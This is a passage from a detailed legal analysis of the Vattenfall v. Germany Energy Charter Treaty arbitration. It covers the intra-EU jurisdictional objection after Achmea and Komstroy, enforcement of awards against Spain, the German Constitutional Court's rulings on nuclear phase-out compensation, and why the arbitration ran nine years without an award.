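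This reluctance is understandable, because German companies also sue other EU states under investment treaties, and in the *Achmea* case Germany had sided with the governments that defended such treaties. After the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument, Germany used the judgment in its own defence and asked the tribunal on 4 April 2018 to dismiss all of Vattenfall's claims. This was almost six years after the request for arbitration and 18 months after the main hearing.

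Vattenfall replied that the objection was far too late. ICSID's rules require a state to object as early as possible, and at the latest by the deadline for its first full written defence, unless it did not yet know the facts behind the objection. Vattenfall argued that a judgment is not a fact and that the relevant articles of the EU treaties had been in force all along.

The tribunal accepted that Germany's objection was not too late, reasoning that the judgment's existence was a new fact, whatever its legal effect, and that Germany had objected at the first opportunity. This was rather generous, because Germany could have made the same argument in 2012 without the judgment. But the tribunal also held that it could examine its jurisdiction at any stage and would have done so here even if Germany had stayed silent. Linklaters' *Vattenfall tribunal maintains jurisdiction over intra-EU Energy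 Charter Treaty claim against Germany* contrasts the decision with *Gavrilovic v. Croatia*, in which an ICSID tribunal dismissed a similar objection as late.

### The Commission's case

The Commission argued that Germany had never offered arbitration to Swedish investors. Article 26 of the ECT covers disputes between a contracting party and an investor of *another* contracting party, over an investment in the first party's "Area". The EU is itself a contracting party, as a "regional economic integration organisation", and its Area consists of the Areas of its member states. On the Commission's reading, a Swedish company that builds in Germany is therefore investing inside a single contracting party. The Commission added that the EU and its members had negotiated the treaty as one bloc, and that the treaty's purpose was to organise energy relations with Russia and Eastern Europe.

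It also responded to the point that the EU had joined the treaty, arguing that the exception in *Achmea* covers only international courts that respect the autonomy of EU law, and that the Vattenfall tribunal existed because of commitments between Sweden and Germany. An ICSID award made the problem in *Achmea* worse, because national courts cannot review such an award on the merits, while German judges could review the Frankfurt award on some grounds.

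If the tribunal did find a conflict between the ECT and the EU treaties, the Commission wanted EU law to prevail. Germany and Sweden had reaffirmed the relevant EU rules after ratifying the ECT, so the Commission considered those rules either the later agreement or an amendment of the ECT between the two countries.

Germany supported most of this and added its own argument that Vattenfall would be violating EU law simply by continuing the arbitration, and that Sweden, as its owner, would be responsible. The tribunal declined to rule on that argument.

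### Which law governed the tribunal's jurisdiction

Before interpreting the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT), the arbitrators had to decide whether EU law applied. Germany relied on Article 26(6), which requires tribunals to decide "the issues in dispute" under the ECT and applicable rules of international law. Germany argued that those rules include EU law, and that EU law ranks above the ECT between member states.

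The tribunal found that Article 26(6) only determines which law arbitrators apply when they decide whether a state has broken its promises to an investor, because Article 26(1) describes the disputes in question as alleged breaches of the investment chapter. Whether arbitrators may hear a case depends on the state's consent, which is in Article 26 itself. The tribunal therefore had to interpret that article under the ordinary rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

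The tribunal rejected Vattenfall's argument that EU law, being autonomous, is not international law. It reasoned that EU law comes from treaties between states, and it accepted that the Court's interpretation of those treaties is also part of international law. This gave the Commission a possible argument, because the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties.

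The tribunal still refused to use EU law in this way. It held that such rules can help explain a treaty's words but cannot replace them. It also objected that the same sentence in the ECT would then mean one thing for a Swedish investor in Germany and another for a Japanese one, although all the parties had signed the same text. Finally, it could not find a clear rule in *Achmea* to apply. That judgment concerned a treaty between two states and did not mention the ECT. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Wathelet, had distinguished between the two kinds of treaty, and the tribunal in *Masdar v. Spain* had noted a few months earlier that the judgment did not reject his view.

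### Article 26, Article 16 and the missing clause

With EU law set aside, the treaty's text favoured Vattenfall. Under Article 26(3), each contracting party gives its "unconditional consent" to arbitration, and Germany and Sweden were both contracting parties. The tribunal found nothing in those words that excluded investors from the EU. It rejected the Commission's reading of "Area" because the treaty defines the EU's Area as the Areas of its member states, so each state still has its own. A Swedish investor in Germany could therefore be investing in both Germany's Area and the EU's.

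The negotiating history also worked against Germany. Since 1988, the EU has sometimes insisted on a disconnection clause when it joins a treaty together with its member states, under which the treaty does not apply between those members. The EU proposed such a clause for the ECT, but the negotiators dropped it. The Commission called the clause superfluous, but that makes it hard to explain why the EU proposed it. The tribunal concluded that the negotiators had left it out on purpose.

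The arbitrators thought that Article 16 offered a simpler route to the same result. It applies when contracting parties have also signed another agreement, earlier or later, on investment protection or dispute settlement. Neither agreement may override a rule in the other that is more favourable to the investor. The tribunal reasoned that Germany's objection failed whether or not the EU treaties and the ECT deal with the same subject. If they deal with different subjects, they do not conflict, and if they deal with the same one, Article 16 protects the investor's right to arbitrate.

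The tribunal saw no conflict but still went through Germany's remaining arguments. It doubted that the EU rules were later than the ECT, because Articles 267 and 344 have existed in similar form since the 1957 Treaty of Rome. It also found that Germany and Sweden could not have amended the ECT between themselves by reaffirming EU law, because Article 16 of the ECT ruled out such a change. Germany inferred from Article 351 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which protects member states' older agreements with outside countries, that EU law must override agreements among the members themselves. The tribunal preferred the express rule in Article 16 to a rule inferred from Article 351's silence on such agreements.

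Germany also suggested that the tribunal could ask the Court of Justice for a ruling if it was in doubt, but admitted that it expected the Court to refuse, since a tribunal is not a court of a member state. The arbitrators saw no need to ask. On 31 August 2018 they rejected Germany's objection and let the case proceed. The tribunal wrote that if the EU and its members disliked the result, they should change the treaty.

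The decision is persuasive as a reading of the ECT. The "no conflict" half of the dilemma is less persuasive, because it relied heavily on the Court of Justice not having addressed the ECT, which the Court could do at any time. The deeper disagreement is that the arbitrators got their authority from the ECT and asked what it allowed, while the Court gets its authority from the EU treaties, which for its purposes rank above any agreement between member states.

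### The Court of Justice disagrees

The EU's Court of Justice answered this question in a case that involved no EU country. A Ukrainian company, later succeeded by Komstroy, had won an ECT arbitration against Moldova in 2013 over an unpaid debt from electricity sales. Because the arbitrators had sat in Paris, Moldova challenged the award there, and the Paris Court of Appeal asked the Court of Justice whether such a debt counts as an "investment". Linklaters' *The CJEU extends Achmea to intra-EU Energy Charter Treaty arbitrations* calls the case "an unlikely contender" for settling the intra-EU question.

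On 2 September 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless held in *Republic of Moldova v Komstroy* that Article 26 does not apply between a member state and an investor from another member state. The court drew the opposite conclusion from Vattenfall's best argument. Because the EU had joined the ECT, the treaty was part of EU law, so arbitrators who applied it were always interpreting EU law. It made no difference that countries outside the EU had also signed. Between two member states such as Sweden and Germany, Article 26 worked just like the clause in *Achmea*.

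The Court could have decided the case without any of this, because its finding that the debt was not an investment answered the Paris court's question. Dashwood (2022), a British barrister who had argued against extending *Achmea* to the ECT, complained that the Court had settled such a controversial point "effectively by obiter dictum", meaning in a remark the case did not require. Germany had told the Vattenfall tribunal in 2018 that *Achmea* did not address the ECT because the Court generally avoids such remarks.

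*Komstroy* came too late to help Germany against Vattenfall, since the two sides had agreed to settle six months earlier. But it mattered a great deal to other governments. At the time, 43 intra-EU arbitrations were pending under the ECT, according to CMS's *EU Court of Justice rules against Intra-EU arbitration*, many of them against Spain, which had cut its renewable energy subsidies.

### Collecting an award inside and outside the EU

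The Vattenfall tribunal knew that some courts might refuse to enforce any award it made, but it treated enforcement as a separate matter that did not affect its jurisdiction. The awards against Spain show what can happen when investors try to enforce such an award.

Courts in the EU have to follow *Komstroy*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in July 2023 and held that German courts may declare an intra-EU arbitration inadmissible while it is under way, even at ICSID. One of the cases before it concerned the unsuccessful wind power claim by Irish and German investors. The arbitrators in that claim still accepted jurisdiction.

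The Commission also uses the EU's rules on state aid, which limit the subsidies a government may give to companies. In March 2025 it decided that Spain would be granting unlawful aid if it paid a €101 million award to the Luxembourg and Dutch companies of the infrastructure investor Antin. By August 2026 it was investigating the only payment Spain had made on any of the renewable energy awards (Sánchez de la Cruz, 2026, *Bruselas investiga el único pago que ha hecho España por los laudos*). The state aid argument fits Spain's cases particularly well because those investors were claiming lost subsidies. Compensation for a closed reactor is less obviously state aid.

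Belgian courts have been harder to predict. They matter because Eurocontrol, a Brussels-based air traffic organisation, collects fees on Spain's behalf. In June 2024 a Belgian appeal court authorised a seizure of such fees at the request of Blasket Renewable Investments, an American company that has taken over several awards from the original investors, according to The Diplomat in Spain. The Corner's *Belgian Courts Seize €482 Million from Spanish State-Owned Enaire* reports a much larger seizure, of 482.4 million euros, after legal action by the investment fund OperaFund. OperaFund was Maltese but had a Swiss co-claimant, so EU law covered only part of that dispute. In October 2026 Spain won a Belgian case against Blasket and recovered 75.7 million euros, according to Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026).

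Investors have done far better outside the EU. The largest award in the leading American case required Spain to pay 290 million euros to Dutch subsidiaries of the American energy company NextEra. Foreign states are normally immune in American courts, but they lose that immunity if they have agreed to arbitrate. Spain argued that under EU law it had never agreed to arbitrate with Dutch companies. AGG's *Sovereign Immunity in Flux* explains that district judges disagreed about this until August 2024, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the investors. The appeals judges treated Spain's EU law objection as a question about the scope of its agreement to arbitrate, not its existence, so the objection did not restore Spain's immunity.

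On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to review that ruling (Mealey's, *High Court Denies Spain’s Petition For Review Of Intra-EU Arbitration Cases*, 2026). Spain is still fighting enforcement in the lower courts. By October, American judges had ruled against it 13 times (El Español, *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España*, 2026). Not all of the American judgments concern EU investors. One, for more than 106 million euros, began with a claim by a Japanese company (Law360, *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*).

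Courts in other countries have reached similar results. Singapore's High Court rejected Spain's defence against the NextEra award in February 2026 (Hanson 2026, *Singapore Court Upholds €290M NextEra Award Against Spain*), and Spain lost its appeal there in October. In March the UK Supreme Court ruled on the Antin award that the Commission had told Spain not to pay. It held that a state that has joined the ICSID Convention cannot use immunity to stop an English court from registering an award (CMS, *Supreme Court confirms the scope of state immunity*). These courts treat the Convention as a promise Spain made to every member, including those outside the EU.

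Registering an award does not guarantee payment. Spain had 27 unpaid awards worth 1.75 billion euros in October 2026, according to El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026). If Germany had lost to Vattenfall and refused to pay, the company would probably have had to collect in places like New York, London or Singapore. That would have been slow, but Germany owns a lot abroad and would have disliked years of bad publicity.

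### Reforming the treaty, then leaving it

While the courts disagreed, governments tried to rewrite the ECT and reached a deal in June 2022. The new text would state expressly that an investor from one member of a regional organisation cannot use the treaty's arbitration clause against another member. Negotiators had dropped roughly the same provision in the 1990s. The new text would also let countries end protection for fossil fuel investments, which the EU planned to do after ten years for most existing ones.

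Several EU governments thought the reform did too little, too slowly. Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands and others announced in late 2022 that they would leave the treaty, and the EU could not agree to approve the reform. The remaining members adopted it in December 2024 and began applying it provisionally in September 2025. By then Germany had been out of the treaty for almost two years, so the old text still governs claims against it.

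A country's withdrawal from the treaty takes effect one year after it gives notice, and the sunset clause in Article 47(3) then protects existing investments for another 20 years.

| Party | Withdrawal took effect | Existing investments keep their protection until |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20 December 2023 | 20 December 2043 |
| European Union | 28 June 2025 | 28 June 2045 |

The clause has real consequences. Italy left at the start of 2016 and has faced new claims since.

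EU governments have tried to stop the arbitration clause, Article 26, from applying between member states. On 26 June 2024 the EU and all its member states except Hungary declared that Article 26 had never allowed intra-EU arbitration, and that the sunset clause could not extend a right that had never existed. They also initialled a formal agreement to the same effect, which each party has to ratify.

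It is uncertain whether arbitrators will accept the declaration, and the Vattenfall decision can support either side. The tribunal said the governments could have excluded EU investors through a "supplementary instrument", and the declaration is one. But the tribunal also held that Article 16 prevents some of the parties from agreeing among themselves to take away an investor's right to arbitrate. The declaration is probably weakest against investors who had already filed their claims, because under the ICSID Convention a state cannot withdraw its consent once both sides have consented.

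### Who can still bring a claim against Germany

A Swedish company in Vattenfall's position would have a much harder time suing Germany in late 2026. It could still file a claim, and ICSID arbitrators might well accept it, as they did in the wind power case. But a German court could declare the arbitration inadmissible, no EU court should enforce the award, and the company would have to collect outside the EU. The choice of arbitration rules would also matter more than it did in 2012. In *Green Power v. Spain* (2022), a tribunal sitting in Stockholm under Swedish arbitration law declined jurisdiction over an intra-EU claim. An ICSID tribunal has no legal seat in any country, so it does not have to follow a national arbitration law.

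Moving the investment to a company outside the EU, as law firms suggested after *Komstroy*, would not help much now, because the ECT's sunset clause protects only investments that already existed when Germany left the treaty. A Swiss company that bought a German power plant in 2026 could not bring a claim against Germany under the ECT.

The investors with a clear right to sue are those from ECT countries outside the EU, such as Switzerland, Japan and Turkey, if they invested in German energy before 20 December 2023. They can bring claims against Germany until 20 December 2043. One of them is Azienda Elettrica Ticinese, the Swiss coal investor, to which the intra-EU objection does not apply. British investors are probably in the same position, because the United Kingdom was still a member of the ECT when Germany left it.

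## What did Vattenfall win in the German courts?

Vattenfall won two rulings from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, but neither awarded it money. In December 2016 the court held that parts of the 13th Amendment violated the company's property rights, and in September 2020 it held that parliament had still not remedied the violation. Together, the rulings established which of Vattenfall's losses deserved compensation under German law.

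### Why a company owned by Sweden could complain

The judges had to make an exception to hear Vattenfall, which is owned by the Swedish state. The usual reason for excluding state-owned companies is that a state cannot claim rights it owes to others. That reason did not fully apply here, since the German constitution does not bind Sweden. But the right to property is meant to protect private people, and Vattenfall had no private owners.

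The Federal Constitutional Court relied on EU law to resolve the question. Vattenfall's Swedish parent had used its freedom of establishment, which is the right of a company from one member state to set up a business in another. This right also covers state-owned companies that operate for profit. Vattenfall had no other effective way to challenge the statute in Germany, because ordinary courts there cannot declare an act of parliament unconstitutional. Its private competitors could bring a constitutional complaint, and a company owned by a German public body could at least rely on that body to defend its interests. The judges saw no good reason to leave only the foreign company without protection.

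EU law therefore helped Vattenfall bring its case before Germany's highest court, and 16 months later Germany cited EU law to try to end the arbitration. The exception has not helped German public companies. In August 2020 the court rejected a mostly municipally owned company's urgent application against the coal phase-out because the company had no fundamental rights to assert (Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Erfolgloser Eilantrag eines mittelbar überwiegend in kommunaler Hand liegenden, privatrechtlich organisierten Unternehmens* (2020)).

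### What the 2016 judgment upheld

The judges upheld the phase-out itself. They held that parliament may end the use of a high-risk technology because the public has become less willing to accept the risk, even if nobody has discovered a new danger. Parliament could also cancel the extra electricity volumes it had granted in 2010 without compensating the owners. It had granted them for reasons of energy policy, not in return for anything the owners had built or given up, and the owners had held them for only a few months.

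The judges also decided that Germany had not expropriated anyone. Under the German constitution, an expropriation requires the state to take property for itself or for somebody else. Germany had closed the reactors but had not acquired them. The judges treated the closures as a limit on how the owners could use their property. The state can usually impose such a limit without compensation, unless the burden on the owner is disproportionate.

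### What it faulted

The burden was disproportionate for the volumes that Vattenfall had held since 2002. Even using its share of Brokdorf, the company would be unable to generate about 46 TWh of them, roughly two thirds of what it had left at the end of 2010. These volumes had much stronger protection than those of 2010 because they were a form of compensation. Parliament had granted them in 2002 when it took away the owners' right to run their plants indefinitely, and the government had promised to let the plants run undisturbed until the volumes were used up. The judges held that a change in political opinion was not enough to justify breaking such a promise early, and that the state could do so only if keeping it would seriously harm the public.

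They thought the harm would have been fairly small. Letting Vattenfall and RWE use their stranded volumes would have meant running one reactor for about eight and a half more years, compared with about 262 reactor-years in the whole 2002 allocation. Parliament could even have kept the final closing date of 2022 and rearranged the earlier ones.

Vattenfall had also fared worse than its competitors. E.ON could generate at least 35 TWh more than its own volumes required, and EnBW at least 9 TWh more. The judges found no good reason for putting Krümmel among the first plants to close. It had run for 27 years and was the only reactor that fell well short of the 32 years on which the 2002 deal was based. The government cited safety only after the case had gone to court, and it named no specific, current defect at the plant. The judges wrote that the government should have dealt with any such defect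 through the ordinary powers of nuclear supervision.

The judges also rejected the argument that Vattenfall had caused its own loss through the long outages at Krümmel. The 2002 law did not require operators to hurry, so they could allow for technical downtime. This finding was useful to Vattenfall in the arbitration, but it did not settle the dispute there over the outages. The constitutional judges were deciding whether parliament had treated the owners fairly, so arbitrators calculating damages would still have had to estimate whether and when Krümmel would have restarted.

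The second fault was that parliament provided no compensation for investments that owners made in their plants because of the 2010 extension, between 28 October 2010, when parliament voted for it, and 16 March 2011, when the government announced the moratorium. This part of the judgment was worth little or nothing to Vattenfall, although Páez-Salgado puts it at the centre of her summary. The judges' examples came from E.ON and RWE, and the government's later compensation bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), gave money for such investments to EnBW, E.ON and RWE but not to Vattenfall.

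Vattenfall lost more than it won in this judgment, measured in electricity. Its shares in Krümmel, Brunsbüttel and Brokdorf entitled it to about 119 TWh of the volumes added in 2010, and Germany could cancel all of that without compensation. The judgment protected only the 46 TWh from 2002. The arbitration was Vattenfall's only remaining chance to get money for the lost extension.

The closing dates stayed in force, and the judges gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct the law. Parliament could let some plants run longer, ensure the companies could sell their volumes on reasonable terms, or pay compensation, which did not have to equal the full value. Vattenfall welcomed the judgment but pointed out that it did not settle the amount, type or timing of compensation.

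### The compensation law that never took effect

Parliament responded with the 16th Amendment of July 2018, which promised money for unused volumes and for the devalued investments. The payments might count as state aid, which the European Commission has to approve, so the law was to take effect only when the Commission approved it or gave binding notice that it did not need approval.

Germany never formally submitted the law to the Commission. It asked informally, and on 4 July 2018 the Commission's competition department wrote back that its staff did not think a formal application was necessary. The environment ministry then announced in the official gazette that the Commission had given binding notice and that the law was in force.

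Vattenfall challenged the letter before the EU's General Court and lost in July 2019, because the letter was informal guidance with no legal effect and so could not be challenged. This defeat helped Vattenfall win in Germany. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) cited the General Court's reasoning and concluded that a letter that did not bind the Commission could not be a binding notice. The ministry's announcement did not change this, so the 16th Amendment had never entered into force.

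Germany could easily have avoided this. When an earlier law on nuclear waste contained the same condition, the government made a formal application as a precaution. Parliament could also have changed the condition afterwards. The legal scholar Markus Ludwigs called the defeat avoidable and predictable in *Vermeidbar und vorhersagbar* (Verfassungsblog, 2020). More than two years after the deadline, Germany still had no compensation rule for any of the companies.

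### Why selling to E.ON first was unreasonable

The judges added that parliament could not solve the problem by bringing the same law into force properly. They objected mainly to the law's duty to sell. Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2020), explains that the law treated sales to competitors as the normal solution and state compensation as a fallback. Vattenfall could apply for public money only in 2023, for volumes still unused at the end of 2022, and had to prove that it had made serious efforts since July 2018 to sell them on "appropriate" terms.

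A duty to sell first makes some sense, because taxpayers do not have to pay for volumes that a competitor buys. The judges accepted that the state need not compensate a company that refuses a reasonable offer. But Vattenfall could not know which offers were reasonable, because the environment ministry would decide this after 2022, and a court could review the decision only after that. Alpmann Schmidt's *Entschädigungsregelung für Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2021), a case note for law students, quotes the judges' point that by then no reactor would be running, so Vattenfall could no longer sell at a different price. Vattenfall therefore had to accept a possibly unfair price or risk getting nothing.

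E.ON was well placed to use this. In 2016 the judges estimated that it held two thirds to three quarters of the buying power and EnBW the rest, and in 2020 they described E.ON as essentially the only buyer left. E.ON needed the volumes less than Vattenfall needed to sell them, and it knew that Vattenfall might lose its claim against the state if it turned down an offer.

*Referentenentwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), Vattenfall's comments on the draft of the next compensation law, reports that the two companies agreed in 2019 on a price of 27.83 euros per megawatt-hour for some of the volumes. Vattenfall says this was far below their full value and that it agreed only because of the duty to sell, which turned out a year later never to have been in force. Germany later compensated Vattenfall at 33.22 euros. By that measure, the pressure to sell led Vattenfall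 to accept about a sixth less than the volumes were worth, a smaller loss than its description suggests.

E.ON's part ownership of the plants caused another problem. The law limited compensation to half of Krümmel's unused volume and two thirds of Brunsbüttel's, to match Vattenfall's shares. But it promised the money to the partnerships that held the operating licences, and E.ON was a partner in both. If the state paid for half of Krümmel's volume and E.ON took half of the payment, Vattenfall would be compensated for only a quarter. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the order, *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the judges did not decide whether this reading was correct, but held that the law was too vague and that parliament could not leave the details to the companies.

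The political reaction was dismissive. Clean Energy Wire's *Court forces Germany to revisit phase-out compensation for nuclear operators* quotes the environment minister, Svenja Schulze, as calling compensation a "marginal issue". It was marginal to the phase-out as a whole, but the stranded volumes made up most of the volumes Vattenfall had left from 2002. Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a Green member of parliament, called the company's claims "impertinent" because safety deficiencies had kept both plants offline for years. In 2016 the judges had already considered Krümmel's outages and found no current safety problem that justified treating the plant differently.

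### The court and the tribunal compared

Vattenfall was complaining about the same law in both places, but the two proceedings could give it very different things.

| | Federal Constitutional Court | ICSID tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Owners whose rights the law directly affects, including E.ON and RWE; Vattenfall only by exception | Investors from other treaty states; Germany disputed the rights of their German subsidiaries |
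| What it protects | Each plant and its use, including the volumes | The investment, which Germany defined as a stake in an energy company |
| Main standard | Proportionality, legitimate expectations and equal treatment | The treaty's rules on expropriation, fair treatment and discrimination |
| Remedy | Parliament must correct the law | Damages |
| Is full value owed? | Not necessarily | For expropriation, yes: fair market value plus interest |
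| Speed | First judgment in 2016, second in 2020 | No decision on the merits by the 2021 settlement |

Vattenfall's expropriation claim could have ended differently in arbitration, because the German judges looked for something that the state had gained, while arbitrators usually look at how much the investor has lost. Germany therefore could not simply use the 2016 judgment to defeat the claim under the treaty. But the judges had agreed that closing the plants served the public interest and had accepted the cancellation of the 2010 volumes, which fitted Germany's argument that states may regulate dangerous industries without paying.

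The main drawback of the German route was its weaker remedy. When parliament missed the 2018 deadline, the judges could tell it again to act, and in 2020 they told it to do so as soon as possible, without setting a new date. They could not calculate Vattenfall's loss and order the finance ministry to pay it.

### How each side used the rulings in the arbitration

After parliament passed the 16th Amendment, Germany told the arbitrators that Vattenfall no longer had a claim, because German law now provided compensation. The 2020 order defeated this argument. Páez-Salgado reports that at a hearing that began nine days after the order was published, Vattenfall's lawyers said that the 16th Amendment was now irrelevant and that the order showed why the company had needed arbitration. They also said that Germany had paid nothing ten years after the constitutional challenge. This overstated the delay,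 since the complaint dated from 2012 and the 13th Amendment itself was just over nine years old.

Germany's lawyers attacked the size of the treaty claim by pointing out that the constitutional judges had not dealt with damages. They also accused Vattenfall of inflating its loss by using "ex ante" prices, the electricity prices people expected at the time of the closure. German wholesale prices fell sharply in the following years, so a calculation based on expectations in 2011 would give a much larger loss than one based on what the plants could actually have earned. Vattenfall could reasonably answer that a buyer in 2011 would also have had to rely on forecasts. The German rulings could not settle this dispute because they set no price.

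### Did Vattenfall need the arbitration?

Critics of investment arbitration can make a good case that Vattenfall didn't need it. An independent court gave the company a full hearing despite its Swedish state ownership, and ruled against the government twice. The best evidence is RWE, which could not use the treaty but won the same ruling on its 2002 volumes and later received the same 33.22 euros per megawatt-hour. The arbitration may have put pressure on Germany to settle, which would have helped RWE too, but the equal price makes it hard to argue that Vattenfall needed a treaty claim to get fair treatment.

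Vattenfall's answer is that a favourable ruling is not payment. In its March 2021 comments, it noted that constructive talks had begun only after almost ten years and complained that the proposed compensation included no interest for that time. Even if the 16th Amendment had worked, Vattenfall could not have applied for state money until 2023, more than eleven years after the closures. By 2021 there were also lawsuits about the failed law. In one, E.ON's nuclear subsidiary demanded 44 TWh of Krümmel's volume, equal to E.ON's half, free of charge or for 8.16 euros per megawatt-hour.

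The delay strongly supports Vattenfall's decisions to file the arbitration in 2012, when it did not know whether the German court would hear its case, and to continue it after 2018. It gives less support to the idea that arbitration is faster. Vattenfall had said publicly that it could not wait several years for a constitutional case, but the constitutional court ruled first, less than two months after the arbitrators held their main hearing. The arbitrators had still not decided the claim when the government drafted its new compensation law in early 2021.

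## Why did the arbitration run nine years without an award?

The arbitration ran for almost nine years because both sides kept raising objections and filing new evidence, and because the arbitrators reopened the question of damages two years after the main hearing. Vattenfall filed its claim in May 2012, and the two sides suspended the case on 11 March 2021, four weeks before their closing submissions were due. In the closing order that ICSID published, the arbitrators blamed the "extraordinary length" on the complexity of the case and the "procedural conduct of the Parties", but did not mention their own considerable part in the delay.

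| Period | What took the time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 to February 2013 | Choosing the arbitrators and replacing one | 9 months |
| February 2013 to October 2016 | Written arguments and evidence | 3 years 7 months |
| October 2016 to September 2017 | Main hearing and follow-up submissions | 11 months |
| September 2017 to October 2018 | Deliberations and the EU law objection | 13 months |
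| October 2018 to March 2021 | Eight new questions, two challenges to the arbitrators, second hearing | 2 years 4 months |

### Getting to a hearing

Daniel Price's resignation in January 2013 delayed the case by about six weeks, because ICSID's rules required it to stop until his replacement accepted the post. Price said he wanted to avoid "any unnecessary delay". He resigned on the day Germany wrote that his latest answer about his disclosures was unsatisfactory.

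The tribunal made a more important decision in 2014. Germany had asked it to rule on jurisdiction before hearing arguments on the treaty breaches or damages, and it refused after 16 days. Splitting a case this way saves years if the state wins the first phase but adds a phase if it loses. The tribunal offered instead to leave damages for a later phase, but neither side asked for that, so both had to pay for expensive work on damages before they knew whether Germany was liable.

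The refusal looks worse in hindsight, because four years later the arbitrators were still unsure whether Vattenfall's German subsidiaries could bring claims. An early ruling would have settled that, though the Swedish parent's claim would probably have continued.

Written arguments took up most of the time before the hearing. Each side filed two main submissions, and the first three of the four came about a year apart. Vattenfall's first submission alone included eight witness statements and four expert reports.

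The two sides also fought repeatedly over documents. The tribunal issued 47 procedural orders, many of them about what a party had to hand over or was allowed to file. Vattenfall needed two orders and three months to get the transcript of the Merkel interview into evidence. The tribunal refused to admit a transcript of the German constitutional court's March 2016 hearing, and struck it out when Vattenfall filed it anyway a month later. These disputes mostly ran alongside the written arguments, so before the hearing they probably added more cost than delay.

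The main hearing took place in Washington from 10 to 21 October 2016 and covered jurisdiction, the alleged breaches and damages. Disputes after the hearing did slow the case. Many witnesses had testified in German through interpreters, and the parties disagreed over whether the English transcript should record the interpreters' words or correct their mistakes. The tribunal ordered both versions, and the second was not ready until late April 2017. The parties also failed to agree on an English translation of the constitutional judgment of December 2016, so each filed its own. The nuclear fuel tax ruling of June 2017 then led to another round of expert reports.

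### The eight questions

According to Siblesz, ICSID told the parties in December 2017 to expect a decision in the first quarter of 2018. The *Achmea* judgment and Germany's EU law objection then occupied the tribunal until the end of August. In June the arbitrators had said they expected to rule in the autumn, but on 26 October 2018 they sent the parties eight questions instead.

The first seven questions concerned the German subsidiaries and needed only legal argument. The eighth was what the damages would be if the arbitrators valued the loss as of 29 June 2011, the day before the Bundestag passed the closure law. Vattenfall had used 14 March 2011, and Germany wanted a calculation based on what had happened since. The arbitrators allowed new evidence only on this question.

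The arbitrators originally gave the parties 28 days to answer. Vattenfall called adjusting to the new date "straightforward" and answered all eight questions in March 2019. Germany said it needed a complete update of its valuation evidence and at least six months, and answered the eighth question that October. Another round of submissions followed, and the second hearing took place by video in November 2020, just over two years after the arbitrators asked the question.

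The tribunal had a chance to avoid most of this. In April 2019 it proposed to decide jurisdiction and liability first and to return to damages only if Germany lost. Vattenfall agreed and expected a decision "without substantial delay". Germany objected strongly, arguing that liability and damages were intertwined and that the tribunal had already held a hearing on both. The tribunal dropped the plan within three weeks. Vattenfall then offered to withdraw its answer to the eighth question so that the tribunal could decide on the existing evidence, but Germany refused and the tribunal kept the question.

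Not ruling on liability separately was probably the tribunal's most damaging mistake. With a ruling in 2019 or 2020, both sides would have known whether Germany owed anything, and other governments would have had a precedent even if the parties had later settled the amount. ICSID's rules allowed the arbitrators to split the case without Germany's consent, though Germany's objection was understandable because the arbitrators themselves had put all the issues into one hearing.

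Vattenfall also added to the delay. It twice asked the tribunal to strike out large parts of Germany's answers on the eighth question, and failed both times. It reduced its claim six times as it sold unused electricity volumes and salvaged parts, and most of these led to more letters about what it had to disclose. By September 2019 the correspondence had become so hostile that the tribunal noted "very serious accusations of conspiracy, manipulation of the arbitration proceedings, bad faith conduct". It told the parties to support such accusations with evidence or drop them. Germany filed a full submission accusing Vattenfall, its lawyers and several of its experts of bad faith, but the tribunal never ruled on it.

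### Germany's attempts to remove the arbitrators

Germany twice asked ICSID to remove all three arbitrators, including its own appointee, Vaughan Lowe. Article 57 of the ICSID Convention allows the removal of an arbitrator who shows a "manifest lack" of certain qualities, including the ability to exercise independent judgment. The challenger must point to facts from which a reasonable outsider would conclude that the arbitrator is obviously not impartial. It does not have to prove actual bias, but its own suspicions do not count.

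When a party challenges one arbitrator, the other two normally decide the challenge. A challenge to a majority of the tribunal goes to the chairman of ICSID's Administrative Council, who is the president of the World Bank. Germany objected to ICSID's staff being involved in the decision and wanted the Permanent Court of Arbitration to handle it. As a compromise, ICSID asked the court for a non-binding opinion, according to IAReporter's *An update on the Vattenfall v. Germany arbitration*. Siblesz, the court's head, wrote an opinion on each of the two challenges and recommended rejecting both.

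Germany filed the first challenge on 12 November 2018, 17 days after the eight questions. It mainly argued that the arbitrators were helping Vattenfall repair a defective claim. Germany said that if they thought Vattenfall had chosen the wrong valuation date, they had to dismiss the claim, not ask for a new number. Vattenfall replied that tribunals routinely award a different amount from the one claimed, and should hear both sides before they do. Siblesz agreed that arbitrators often test their own analysis on the parties. He added that Germany could apply to annul the award if the tribunal later exceeded its powers.

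Germany's second complaint, of unequal treatment, was stronger. Between December 2017 and May 2018 the tribunal had refused three German requests to file new documents, largely because they came so late in the case. Five months after the last refusal, the tribunal itself invited new evidence. Siblesz answered that a tribunal may ask for material it considers essential and refuse material it does not need. That is a sound answer to an accusation of bias, though Germany's annoyance is understandable.

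Germany also complained that Charles Brower, Price's replacement, had cross-examined its experts aggressively at the 2016 hearing, and that a law partner of Albert Jan van den Berg, the presiding arbitrator, had sat in a separate arbitration about the nuclear fuel tax. Siblesz found that Germany had raised both points far too late. Germany had first raised the second point in January 2018, but declined to seek van den Berg's removal because a replacement would require a new hearing and give Vattenfall "a second bite at the cherry". Ten months later it tried to replace the whole tribunal, which would have had the same drawback.

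Kristalina Georgieva, then acting chairman, rejected the challenge on 6 March 2019 in a two-page letter (ICSID, *Vattenfall AB and others v. Federal Republic of Germany*, 2019).

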